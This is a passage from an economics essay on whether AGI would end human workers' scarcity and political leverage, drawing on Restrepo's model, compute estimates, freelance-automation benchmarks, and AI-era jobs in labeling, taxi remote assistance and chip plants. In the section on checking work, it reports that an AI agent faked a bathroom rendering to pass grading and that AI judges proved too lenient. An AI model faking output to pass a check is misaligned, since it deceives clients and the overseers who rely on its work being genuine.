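where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power used on it, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of human work. If α is 10, then 50 units of computing do as much as 5 hours of human labor. Because the equation adds the two terms, either can be zero. Nobody has to operate or supervise the computers, because supervision is simply another kind of work with its own α.

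Restrepo assumes that α eventually settles at a finite number for every kind of work and that the economy's total computing power grows without limit. He includes physical work by letting computers control machines and counting the energy they use. For work that seems to need a human touch, he assumes that enough computing can make up for its absence. His example is an AI therapist that is available at any hour, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, which might take an enormous but finite amount of computing.

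He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else it becomes ever more valuable. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without its price rising too far. He suggests that bottleneck work might include producing food and energy, science, logistics and delivery, maintaining infrastructure, policing and national security. Earlier machines increased the number of people in several of these roles, such as the truck drivers of the 1945 army and the people who repair drones. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

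Restrepo proves that computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that trucking is a bottleneck, that only people drive trucks, and that the number of drivers is fixed. As the rest of the economy grows, an extra hour of driving becomes more and more valuable. The computing needed to replace that hour costs a finite amount, so eventually the hour is worth more than the computing, and automating it pays off. This argument doesn't apply to supplementary work, because the value of that work stops rising, so people may keep doing some of it forever.

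### Why comparative advantage doesn't make people necessary

According to the theory of comparative advantage, usually credited to David Ricardo, two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Each should concentrate on the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods. Many economists expect the same to hold for people and AI. Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, illustrates this with the footballer Lionel Messi. Even if Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he should play football and leave the knitting to others, because he would lose an hour of football for every hour he knitted.

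The argument depends on Messi having limited time. If the number of Messis kept growing, there would eventually be more than enough for football, and some would knit. In Restrepo's model, computing power keeps growing like this.

Suppose, for example, that each unit of output takes one hour of logistics and one hour of science, and people can work 100 hours in total. Replacing an hour of human science takes 1 unit of computing, and replacing an hour of logistics takes 10. Without computers, people split their time equally and produce 50 units of output. With 1,200 units of computing, output reaches 200. People spend all 100 hours on logistics, where they save the most computing, and computers do all the science and the other 100 hours of logistics. People have specialized, in line with Ricardo's theory, but computers now do half the work in their specialty.

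| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labor share | Fall in output if half of people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 1,200 | 200 | 91 | 45% | 23% |
| 109,000 | 10,000 | 91 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Wages don't fall to zero, because computing isn't free. An hour of human logistics frees 10 units of computing, which can produce about 0.91 units of output elsewhere, so employers will pay that much for it. But the hour frees the same 10 units however much computing the economy has, so wages stop growing while output keeps rising, and labor's share of income tends toward zero. In Susskind's earlier model, wages do fall toward zero.

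Wages for supplementary work are also limited, because employers would automate any job that paid more than the cost of the computing that could replace it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents the surviving jobs as partly good news, since AI might be used for more important things than replacing baristas and novelists. This is less comforting politically, because the surviving jobs are the ones the economy can most easily do without.

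Restrepo also shows that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as they were before AGI. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce and earn as much as before. This argument assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or minerals, workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on the chapter, point out that it compares full automation with no automation, not with today's partial automation. Suppose the example has 1,200 units of computing but computers can't yet do logistics. Output is 100, limited by the 100 hours of human logistics. Most of the computing sits idle, so workers earn the whole 100. When computers become able to do logistics, output doubles but total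 wages fall to 91. If replacing an hour of logistics took only 1 unit of computing instead of 10, output would rise to 650 and wages would fall to 50, the same as in a world without computers.

### Why a wage is not leverage

A wage reflects what one more hour of work is worth to an employer, while workers' leverage depends on what other people lose when many workers stop at once. In an ordinary economy where workers earn 60 percent of income and all production needs some human labor, output would fall to zero if everyone stopped. The owners of the machines would lose their 40 percent too, which is why a general strike threatens them.

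In the last row of the table, output would fall by 91 out of 10,000 if everyone stopped working. The workers were earning exactly that amount, so the owners of the computers would lose nothing. If workers in supplementary jobs stopped, the loss could be slightly larger, but never more than the cost of replacing them with computers. Restrepo ends his chapter by observing that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world, whereas the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today.

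Restrepo's model describes an economy that has finished adjusting, so it leaves out the time needed to replace workers. A strike does its damage in days or weeks, when spare computers and robots might not be available where they are needed. Workers could therefore keep some leverage for as long as replacing them took months, just as British miners had leverage when the government had no large coal stocks.

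Restrepo's model also has no government, but if workers earned 1 percent of income, a government would have to raise nearly all its revenue from the owners of computing. Restrepo suggests sharing their gains through a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and distributing the returns. Either policy would require a government to act for people whose work it does not need.

Thompson and colleagues worry that shareholders of AI companies might gain so much political power that workers would not even be paid what their work is worth. In the lecture summary *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) also lists the growing political power of large technology companies among the problems of a world with too little work. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect that an end to labor scarcity would threaten democratic stability as well as the distribution of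 income. None of them models how these political effects would happen.

### How much computing it would take

Restrepo's conclusions about the labor share apply to the long run, which could be far away by his own figures. He puts the computing power of one human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that of all the world's computers at about 10^21. Even at the low end, 8 billion brains total 8 × 10^25, or 80,000 times as much as the computers. Restrepo's upper figure for a single brain is 10^18, but Lichtenberg gives that as the figure for all human brains combined, which would mean that computers overtook humanity long ago.

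The figure of 10^21 is an estimate from early 2023 and is out of date. The research group Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips by the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, that would have the same computing power. Its data report *Largest AI Data Center* gives a total of 20.2 million at the end of March 2026. Each H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the total is about 4 × 10^22 operations a second, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 80,000 to 2,000. Part of the change may come from Epoch AI counting low-precision operations, which chips do faster than precise ones.

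The result depends even more on how much computing it takes to replace one person, which nobody knows. A computer may not need to match a whole brain to do someone's job. Korinek and Suh note that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation and probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions. Other jobs could take far more computing than a brain uses. The table shows how the gap changes with the amount assumed, and when it would close if computing power kept multiplying by 3.3 each year, the average rate since 2022 in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

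| Operations a second to replace one person | Gap with Restrepo's total | Gap with AI chips in March 2026 | Gap closes in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 8,000,000 | 200,000 | 2036 |
| 10^16 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 2032 |
| 10^15 | 8,000 | 200 | 2030 |
| 10^14 | 800 | 20 | 2028 |

Restrepo's calculation also includes children and retired people, and treats everyone as working around the clock. Fewer than half of people have jobs, and most workers work about a quarter of the hours in a week. Counting only hours worked would cut every gap to roughly a tenth of its size and bring the dates forward by about two years.

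Closing the gap would not immediately make people unnecessary. In Restrepo's model, workers could still earn up to half of all income when the two totals were equal, and up to about 1 percent when the computer total was 100 times the human one. At the recent growth rate, going from equal totals to that point would take a little under four years.

Growth this fast may not last. AI chips with the power of 15 million H100s need over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that efficiency, matching 8 billion people at 10^16 operations per second each would take about 27,000 gigawatts, roughly seven times the world's electricity output. At 10^14 each, it would take a far more plausible 270 gigawatts or so. Chips will become more efficient, but Thompson and colleagues argue that hardware progress is slowing. By their figures,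 annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. But between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

Rulers would not need to replace all 8 billion people to do without most people's cooperation. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty military personnel. Matching their thinking would take about a third of the world's AI chips if each person requires 10^16 operations per second, or about 3 percent if each requires 10^15. An army would also need robots that could do the physical work.

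### If some work stays human or automation is slow

Thompson and colleagues doubt that computers can replace people in every kind of work. Sport is valuable partly because people struggle and achieve things in it. Susskind makes a similar point about chess, which became more popular after computers had beaten the best players. He also expects people to want a person to make some moral judgments, but he cautions that the remaining work may not pay enough to live on. Thompson and colleagues add that the economy could grow without limit even if computers never learned to do such work, as long as they could do enough of the rest. Athletes might keep their jobs, but those jobs wouldn't make them politically necessary, because a government could survive their strike.

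Korinek and Suh consider a more hopeful case, in which some essential tasks are always too complex for machines. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do everything below a certain level, which rises over time. If there is an upper limit to the complexity of human work, machines reach it and wages collapse. They think such a limit may exist, because the brain's computing power is finite. If there is no limit, what happens to wages depends on how fast automation advances compared with how fast machines are built.

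With the values used in the simulations, faster automation raises wage growth until machines are taking over 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Beyond that rate, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18 percent a year wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work and stay there. At that speed, the tasks that only people can do disappear faster than the stock of machines grows. Too few are left to occupy everyone, so some people have to do tasks that machines could also do, which pulls everyone's wages down.

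People can therefore stop being scarce even though the economy still can't run without them. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, machine capacity is ten times human labor, and wages fall by about 85 percent once machines can do around 83 percent of tasks. A strike by everyone would still stop production, because nobody else could do the remaining tasks. But a strike by a few would fail, since employers could replace them with people whose work machines can take over. People's political power would then depend on whether nearly everyone could act together, which is much harder than organizing one mine or one telephone exchange.

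Scarce materials make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, even though some tasks always stay human. After about 25 years, labor is no longer scarce. Thompson and colleagues also think scarce materials could limit economic growth, which would slow the buildup of computing power that Restrepo's results depend on.

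Automation could be slow because it is expensive. Thompson and colleagues cite research on tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimated that employing people for these tasks would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They argue that if costs fall slowly, computing could stop growing before people become unnecessary. But the research dates from 2024 and covers one kind of AI, built separately for each task, so it may be a poor guide to the cost of general-purpose systems.

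A government could also keep people necessary by law. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people although machines could do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their simulation of full automation within 20 years, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts holding automation back in year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

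Voters would have to pass such a law while they still had influence and defend it as the cost rose, so it could not be the source of their political power. Korinek and Suh model a single economy with no foreign rivals. A real government would also have to consider countries that automated faster and could spend the extra output on their armed forces.

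## Evidence from AI in use: who fills the roles it creates

In Restrepo's model, computers eventually take over the work of supervising computers, too. AI already creates enough jobs to start checking this. People review the code it writes, direct it, label its training data, answer questions from driverless cars and wire the buildings that house its chips. All these roles make AI depend on people in new ways, but they keep most people necessary only if people go on filling such roles in large numbers.

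### From writing code to directing it

Software has changed the most so far. The AI company Anthropic uses its model, Claude, as an agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review this work. Up to this point, the change resembles earlier automation, in which a machine took over the central task and people moved to tending the machine.

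But people can't review much of the code line by line. Each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer in 2024 spent two hours a day writing code, and reading it carefully took a fifth as long, or 24 minutes, then reading 45 times as much would take 18 hours a day. Some of the extra code is probably easy to check, and more code doesn't mean more useful software. Still, unless machines do most of the checking, most of the code will go unchecked.

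AI does much of the work in the new roles it creates. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's newest public model tests its own work as it goes and flags results that it can't reproduce. An earlier version, Fable 5, changed code throughout a 50-million-line program at the payments company Stripe in one day, and Anthropic reports that a team would have needed over two months to do this by hand. People can check such work by running tests and reading samples, which takes far fewer people than the work once did.

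Directing agents looks safer than reviewing them, since somebody has to decide what the software is for. How many people this takes depends on how much work an agent can do between instructions. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Work that a person would have had to assign as 27 one-hour tasks may now need only one instruction, though half of the longest jobs will fail and someone has to notice.

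METR found that AI models' time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would reach a month of human work, about 170 hours, in roughly ten months.

Models also direct other models. Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, each working on part of a problem. A person gives one instruction, and the model does the coordinating that a layer of team leaders would have done. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal data, found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast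 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

OpenAI has similarly reported that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*). People still supplied about a quarter of the logged workdays, and at Anthropic people led about three quarters of the research.

None of these figures measures employment. The number of software workers depends on how much more software customers want, just as employment in cotton cloth depended on demand in Bessen's model, and the demand for software may be very large. Young workers may be affected first. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. People who review and direct code mostly learned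 by writing it, so companies that hire fewer beginners will later have fewer people who can do the new jobs. Bainbridge predicted the same problem for operators of automated plants.

### The Remote Labor Index

Programming is only one kind of computer work, and AI companies had strong reasons to automate it first. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range. It uses 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product designs, games and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

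An AI agent gets the client's original instructions and files and produces its own version. Three people compare its version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the finished job. The agent's automation rate is the percentage of projects on which a majority says yes.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Some agents delivered corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, and in November Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, while its nearest competitors scored about 21 percent.

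This rise also affects costs. The July tests allowed up to $150 of computing per project for the leading model. Suppose a client with an average project spends $150 on an AI attempt and hires a freelancer for $633 if it fails. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, this costs $683 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At 41.3 percent, it costs $521. This calculation leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work and assumes that AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects.

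The score is not a share of jobs, because the index leaves out many kinds of work. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the main exclusions as physical work, projects that require dealing with the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge. It also leaves out jobs that depend on a team. Employees often have to work out what needs doing before they start. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the RLI's projects are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole profession.

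In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the standard for an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch is still hiring, including for research and design.

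Together, these tests suggest that people still do most office work but that AI is catching up quickly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text tasks. They found that AI was improving continuously across most of the tasks, with few sudden jumps on narrow groups of them. Gradual improvement gives workers more warning. But workers displaced by earlier machines could often move to tasks the machines could not do, whereas a worker who loses a task to AI will find that it has also improved at related ones.

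Mazeika and colleagues apply this reasoning to jobs that don't exist yet. When the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could retrain for work the calculator could not do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have the general abilities that let people learn new jobs, so it could do the new jobs too. Their argument concerns a system that scores near 100 percent, which none does, and it is hard to test with an index made of existing work. The best available test is to look at jobs that AI has created, starting with the one the index depends on.

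### Checking the work

The Remote Labor Index needs human graders, though the Center for AI Safety, which developed it with the data company Scale AI, tried to automate the grading. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opened both versions of each project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers had calibrated the judge to match human graders on older models. It was far too lenient on two newer models, accepting 17.9 and 18.8 percent of their work when people accepted 6.3 and 8.3 percent.

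One AI agent had faked a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The client wanted an image made from a 3D model, but the agent's 3D model was crude, so it had an image generator draw a good-looking bathroom. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the trick, but AI judges were still poor at using 3D software.

People therefore kept the job of final judge. They kept it because AI was bad at using professional programs, which also made it bad at the projects, so an AI that learns to do the work will probably learn to check it at about the same time. AI already does the first round of checking. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed each project as a demanding client would and sent it back until the work passed.

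Checking also takes little human time. Graders took 11.4 minutes on average, so three of them together spent 34 minutes on a project that had taken a freelancer 28.9 hours, or about 2 percent of the time. They could compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, which a real client could not do, and Mazeika and colleagues expect graders' judgments to become less consistent as AI's work gets more complex. Even if checking took five times as long, it would employ about one person for every ten whose work AI replaced.

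### Counting the new job titles

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, identify seventeen new kinds of jobs around AI agents. Some workers monitor the agents and investigate their failures, some design workflows around them, and some answer to regulators for the agents' decisions. Others are experts who direct agents in their own field, such as a paralegal who assigns document review to an agent but makes the difficult judgments personally.

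The job site Indeed listed about 1,500 American openings for an "AI Reviewer" and 1,460 for an "AI Workflow Designer" in early 2026. By comparison, the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough, because there are many other new job titles and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Both figures are also tiny next to the well over a million people American employers dismiss in an ordinary month.

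Demand for AI skills is much broader than demand for the new titles. The share of Indeed postings related to AI rose from 2.7 percent in March 2025 to 4.8 percent in February 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds rising demand across sectors. Many of these postings are presumably for older jobs whose holders now have to use AI.

The best evidence on what the new work consists of comes from a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared Upwork job postings that involve AI with others. Those involving AI had budgets about 52 percent higher within the same category and month. They also combined tasks that clients had rarely asked one person to do before, even when the number of tasks was similar. This fits Korinek and Suh's view that new jobs recombine old steps. If they are right, a new combination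 of tasks won't protect workers from automation for long.

The higher budgets are what clients offered, which may differ from what freelancers earned. The study mostly reports each category's share of postings, and a category's share can rise while its number of postings falls. Postings overall fell between early 2023 and early 2025, and content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast. Building chatbots and machine-learning models, the largest group of tasks in AI-related postings, fell from 21.8 percent of those postings in 2023 to 17.8 percent in 2025.

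A new job title can also disappear quickly. In 2023 Anthropic advertised for a prompt engineer at up to $335,000 a year. By 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* had called the job obsolete, partly because models had become better at inferring what people meant.

Forecasts of how many new jobs will appear rest on much weaker evidence than these counts. Gupta and Kumar estimate that about 580,000 people in the San Francisco Bay Area work in administrative, financial and legal occupations exposed to AI agents. They assume that 10 to 30 percent of these workers will lose their roles within three years, and that 50 to 80 new roles will appear for every 100 lost. If 10 percent do, 58,000 people would lose their roles and AI would create 29,000 to 46,000 new ones.

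They say they adopted the 50–80 percent range as a plausible bound. It falls within the range of Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the periods before and after 1987. But those estimates covered every kind of new work, including work that no machine made necessary, in an economy whose machines could not do most new tasks. A forecast has to establish whether that pattern will continue.

Gupta and Kumar's own example implies a much lower number. They imagine one person catching the errors of fifty bookkeeping agents. If each agent replaces one bookkeeper, that creates 2 jobs for every 100 lost, the same share as the Remote Labor Index's graders. In the lowest Bay Area case, that would be about 1,200 reviewers. Other new work would add to this, but nobody has measured how much.

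| Estimate | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects AI can complete to a client's standard | 41.3% | Measured by human graders |
| Anthropic's code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% | Company's count |
| Anthropic's research and development led by Claude | 26% | Company's estimate, from ratings by its own models |
| US openings for an "AI Reviewer" | About 1,500 | Listings on one site |
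| Extra budget for AI-related freelance projects | 52% | Measured from budgets in postings |
| Exposed Bay Area workers who lose their role | 10–30% | Assumed |
| New roles for every 100 lost | 50–80 | Assumed |

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* also assumes its rate of new task creation, but it gives a reason to expect a lower rate than in the past. AI automates the kind of mental work where new tasks used to appear most often. That fits the census data, in which most new jobs since 1980 were professional ones. The paper also predicts that companies will stop hiring before they start dismissing people, and a count of job cuts doesn't include jobs that were never advertised.

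### Data labeling

Data labeling employs more people than most new AI roles, and it is older than today's chatbots. Models that recognize pictures learned from images that people had sorted by hand. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted images for ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million images that set off much of the progress of the 2010s. Later, workers rated chatbots' answers so that the models would learn which kind people preferred. At this stage, AI development required tens of thousands of ordinary people to do a job that had not existed before.

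AI soon began doing the simpler labeling. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich found that ChatGPT sorted tweets and news articles more accurately than crowd workers, at less than a third of a cent per label. In a Swiss experiment the same year, between a third and nearly half of crowd workers apparently used AI to write the summaries they were paid for. Anthropic had already published a method that uses a model instead of human raters to judge which of two answers is less harmful.

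People still do the difficult part of training AI. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 data annotators, around a third of the team, and said it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts to write problems for AI and grade the answers, said that autumn it had more than 30,000 contractors, earning over $85 an hour on average. These jobs pay far better than tagging photographs, but far fewer people can do them.

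Also unlike mechanics who repair tanks, expert labelers help train the machine to do their own work. For example, a lawyer who grades a model's contracts helps it write and judge later ones. Demand for each kind of expertise should therefore fall as models get better at it. So far total demand has stayed high because the companies have moved on to harder subjects.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In February 2026 it told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The agents answer questions that cars send when they meet something confusing, such as a blocked lane, but they don't steer. Once a car has the answer, it continues driving itself.

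Filling 70 remote-assistance posts day and night takes about 300 full-time workers. If 3,000 ordinary taxis each ran 100 hours a week, they would need about 7,500 full-time drivers. Waymo also employs people to clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars, but an ordinary taxi company needs some of these workers too. Remote assistance is a new role, but it provides only about one job for every 25 driving jobs.

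Cruise, a Waymo competitor that General Motors later closed, needed many more people. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car, and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The staffing figure covers more kinds of workers than Waymo's, so the two don't give an exact trend.

Some of the new jobs are very small. A Waymo car can't drive off if a passenger leaves a door open, so in early 2026 the company was paying delivery couriers in Atlanta a few dollars to go and close it. Waymo said its future cars would close their own doors.

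The remote agents matter most when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to thousands of dark traffic lights, and many of the cars sent requests for confirmation before crossing. The requests piled up, cars stood still in the streets, and Waymo suspended the service. California also requires a driverless car to have a communication link with a remote operator, so for now the number of agents can't fall to zero.

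### Data centers, chip plants and robots

The roles in computing's physical supply chain look the hardest for AI to take over. AI runs in data centers, where technicians replace failed parts and keep the power and cooling going. Running a data center takes far fewer workers than building one. When Meta announced a data center of more than two gigawatts in Louisiana in 2024, the state expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs.

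Based on the efficiency figure in the previous section, the world's AI chips drew about 13 gigawatts in March 2026. At the Louisiana ratio, about 3,250 permanent staff could have kept them running. The real number must be higher, because smaller sites need more people per gigawatt and the 500 jobs exclude contractors. Ten times 3,250 would be only about a quarter of the number of operators American telephone companies employed in 1920.

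Electricians are a much larger group, with about 800,000 in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected their number to grow by 9 percent between 2024 and 2034. Data centers have added to the demand, but most electricians work on homes, shops and factories, so they would be needed even without AI.

Chip plants employ more permanent staff than data centers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has over 80,000 employees. Robots on overhead rails carry wafers between machines, while people maintain the machines and adjust the process. Workers with these skills are scarce, and in 2023 TSMC delayed opening its first Arizona plant by about a year because it could not find enough people who knew how to install the equipment. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan.

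A general-purpose robot that could do such work doesn't seem to be in commercial use anywhere, but the software is improving fast. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a test in which a model controls simulated robot arms, compared with 27.6 percent for the previous version. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) points out that skill in a simulation doesn't mean a fleet of robots can do the work. Real parts are slippery, worn or misplaced, and hardware breaks. In 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about eleven months. The robot's forearm failed most often, and people had to repair it.

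Loading parts is repetitive, while repairs often differ each time, so repair will probably be among the last of these jobs to go. If robots could repair other robots, one of the oldest ways automation creates new dependence on people would end. In 1964, Theobald thought manufacturers were already close to this.

AI can also make skilled technicians easier to replace, even without robots. A novice with a camera and an earpiece could follow a model's instructions. Chin and colleagues cite research on customer support in which AI help improved the work of the least experienced staff most. If the same holds for repairs, companies could train technicians faster and hire from a much larger pool. People would still do the repairs, but they would lose much of the scarcity that gave them bargaining power.

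### What the remaining workers could bargain for

The table takes the conditions under which earlier strikers won and applies them to the people who now hold roles around AI. Its entries are judgments, since most of these groups have never gone on strike.

| Workers | Essential work | Substitutes scarce | Stoppage would hurt quickly | Can organize | Political standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers at AI companies | Yes | Yes, but less each year | Within weeks | Yes, informally | Yes |
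| Office workers who check AI's output | Partly | Rarely | Within days | Seldom | Yes |
| Data labelers | Yes, as a group | Only the experts | Slowly | Barely | Little, many are abroad |
| Remote helpers for driverless taxis | Yes | No | Within minutes | Possibly | Little, about half are in the Philippines |
| Data-center technicians | Yes | Partly | Depends on spare sites | Possibly | Yes |
| Electricians | For new sites | Yes | Only delays building | Yes | Yes |
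| Chip-plant staff | For new chips | Yes | Yes for the company, slowly for AI users | Varies by country | Yes, in their own country |

AI researchers have shown the most leverage so far. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyze drone video for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, though the Pentagon found other contractors. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within five days. Both groups could win because their employers had no quick way to replace them. It is less certain that such workers are still hard to replace now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and leads a quarter of its research.

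The Google protest shows that a few workers can influence what a government does with a machine, at least for a while. Unlike the Belgian miners who struck for the vote, neither group was asking for anything on behalf of the wider population.

Data labelers have had much less success. In 2023 about 150 workers in Nairobi who had moderated content or labeled data for companies including Facebook and OpenAI voted to form a union. The next year Remotasks, a labeling platform owned by Scale AI, closed to workers in Kenya and moved on to other countries. Waymo's agents could do more immediate damage, as the San Francisco power cut showed. But there are only a few hundred of them, spread across several sites on two continents, and a company could train replacements quickly. Their position resembles that of the New England telephone operators, except that they don't have neighbors who would support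 a strike.

Data centers are also hard to block because, if technicians at one site walk out, the owner can often move the computing to another, much as oil companies redirected their tankers. Moving the work is harder when a single training run fills a whole site or when every site is already busy.

Chip production is more like the coal network, because nearly all of it passes through a few plants. In September 2025 the union at SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes memory chips for AI, won an agreement to put 10 percent of yearly operating profit into bonuses. Workers at its rival Samsung had held that company's first strike the year before, but Samsung said production continued, and the workers returned after a few weeks without a deal.

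Chip workers bargain with companies that lose sales as soon as production stops. Governments that use AI would feel a stoppage much more slowly. A country facing a coal strike could hold out only as long as its stocks lasted, but chips keep working for years after they leave the plant. If every chip worker in Taiwan and South Korea stopped work tomorrow, the AI systems already running would keep running, and the strike would delay only new ones.
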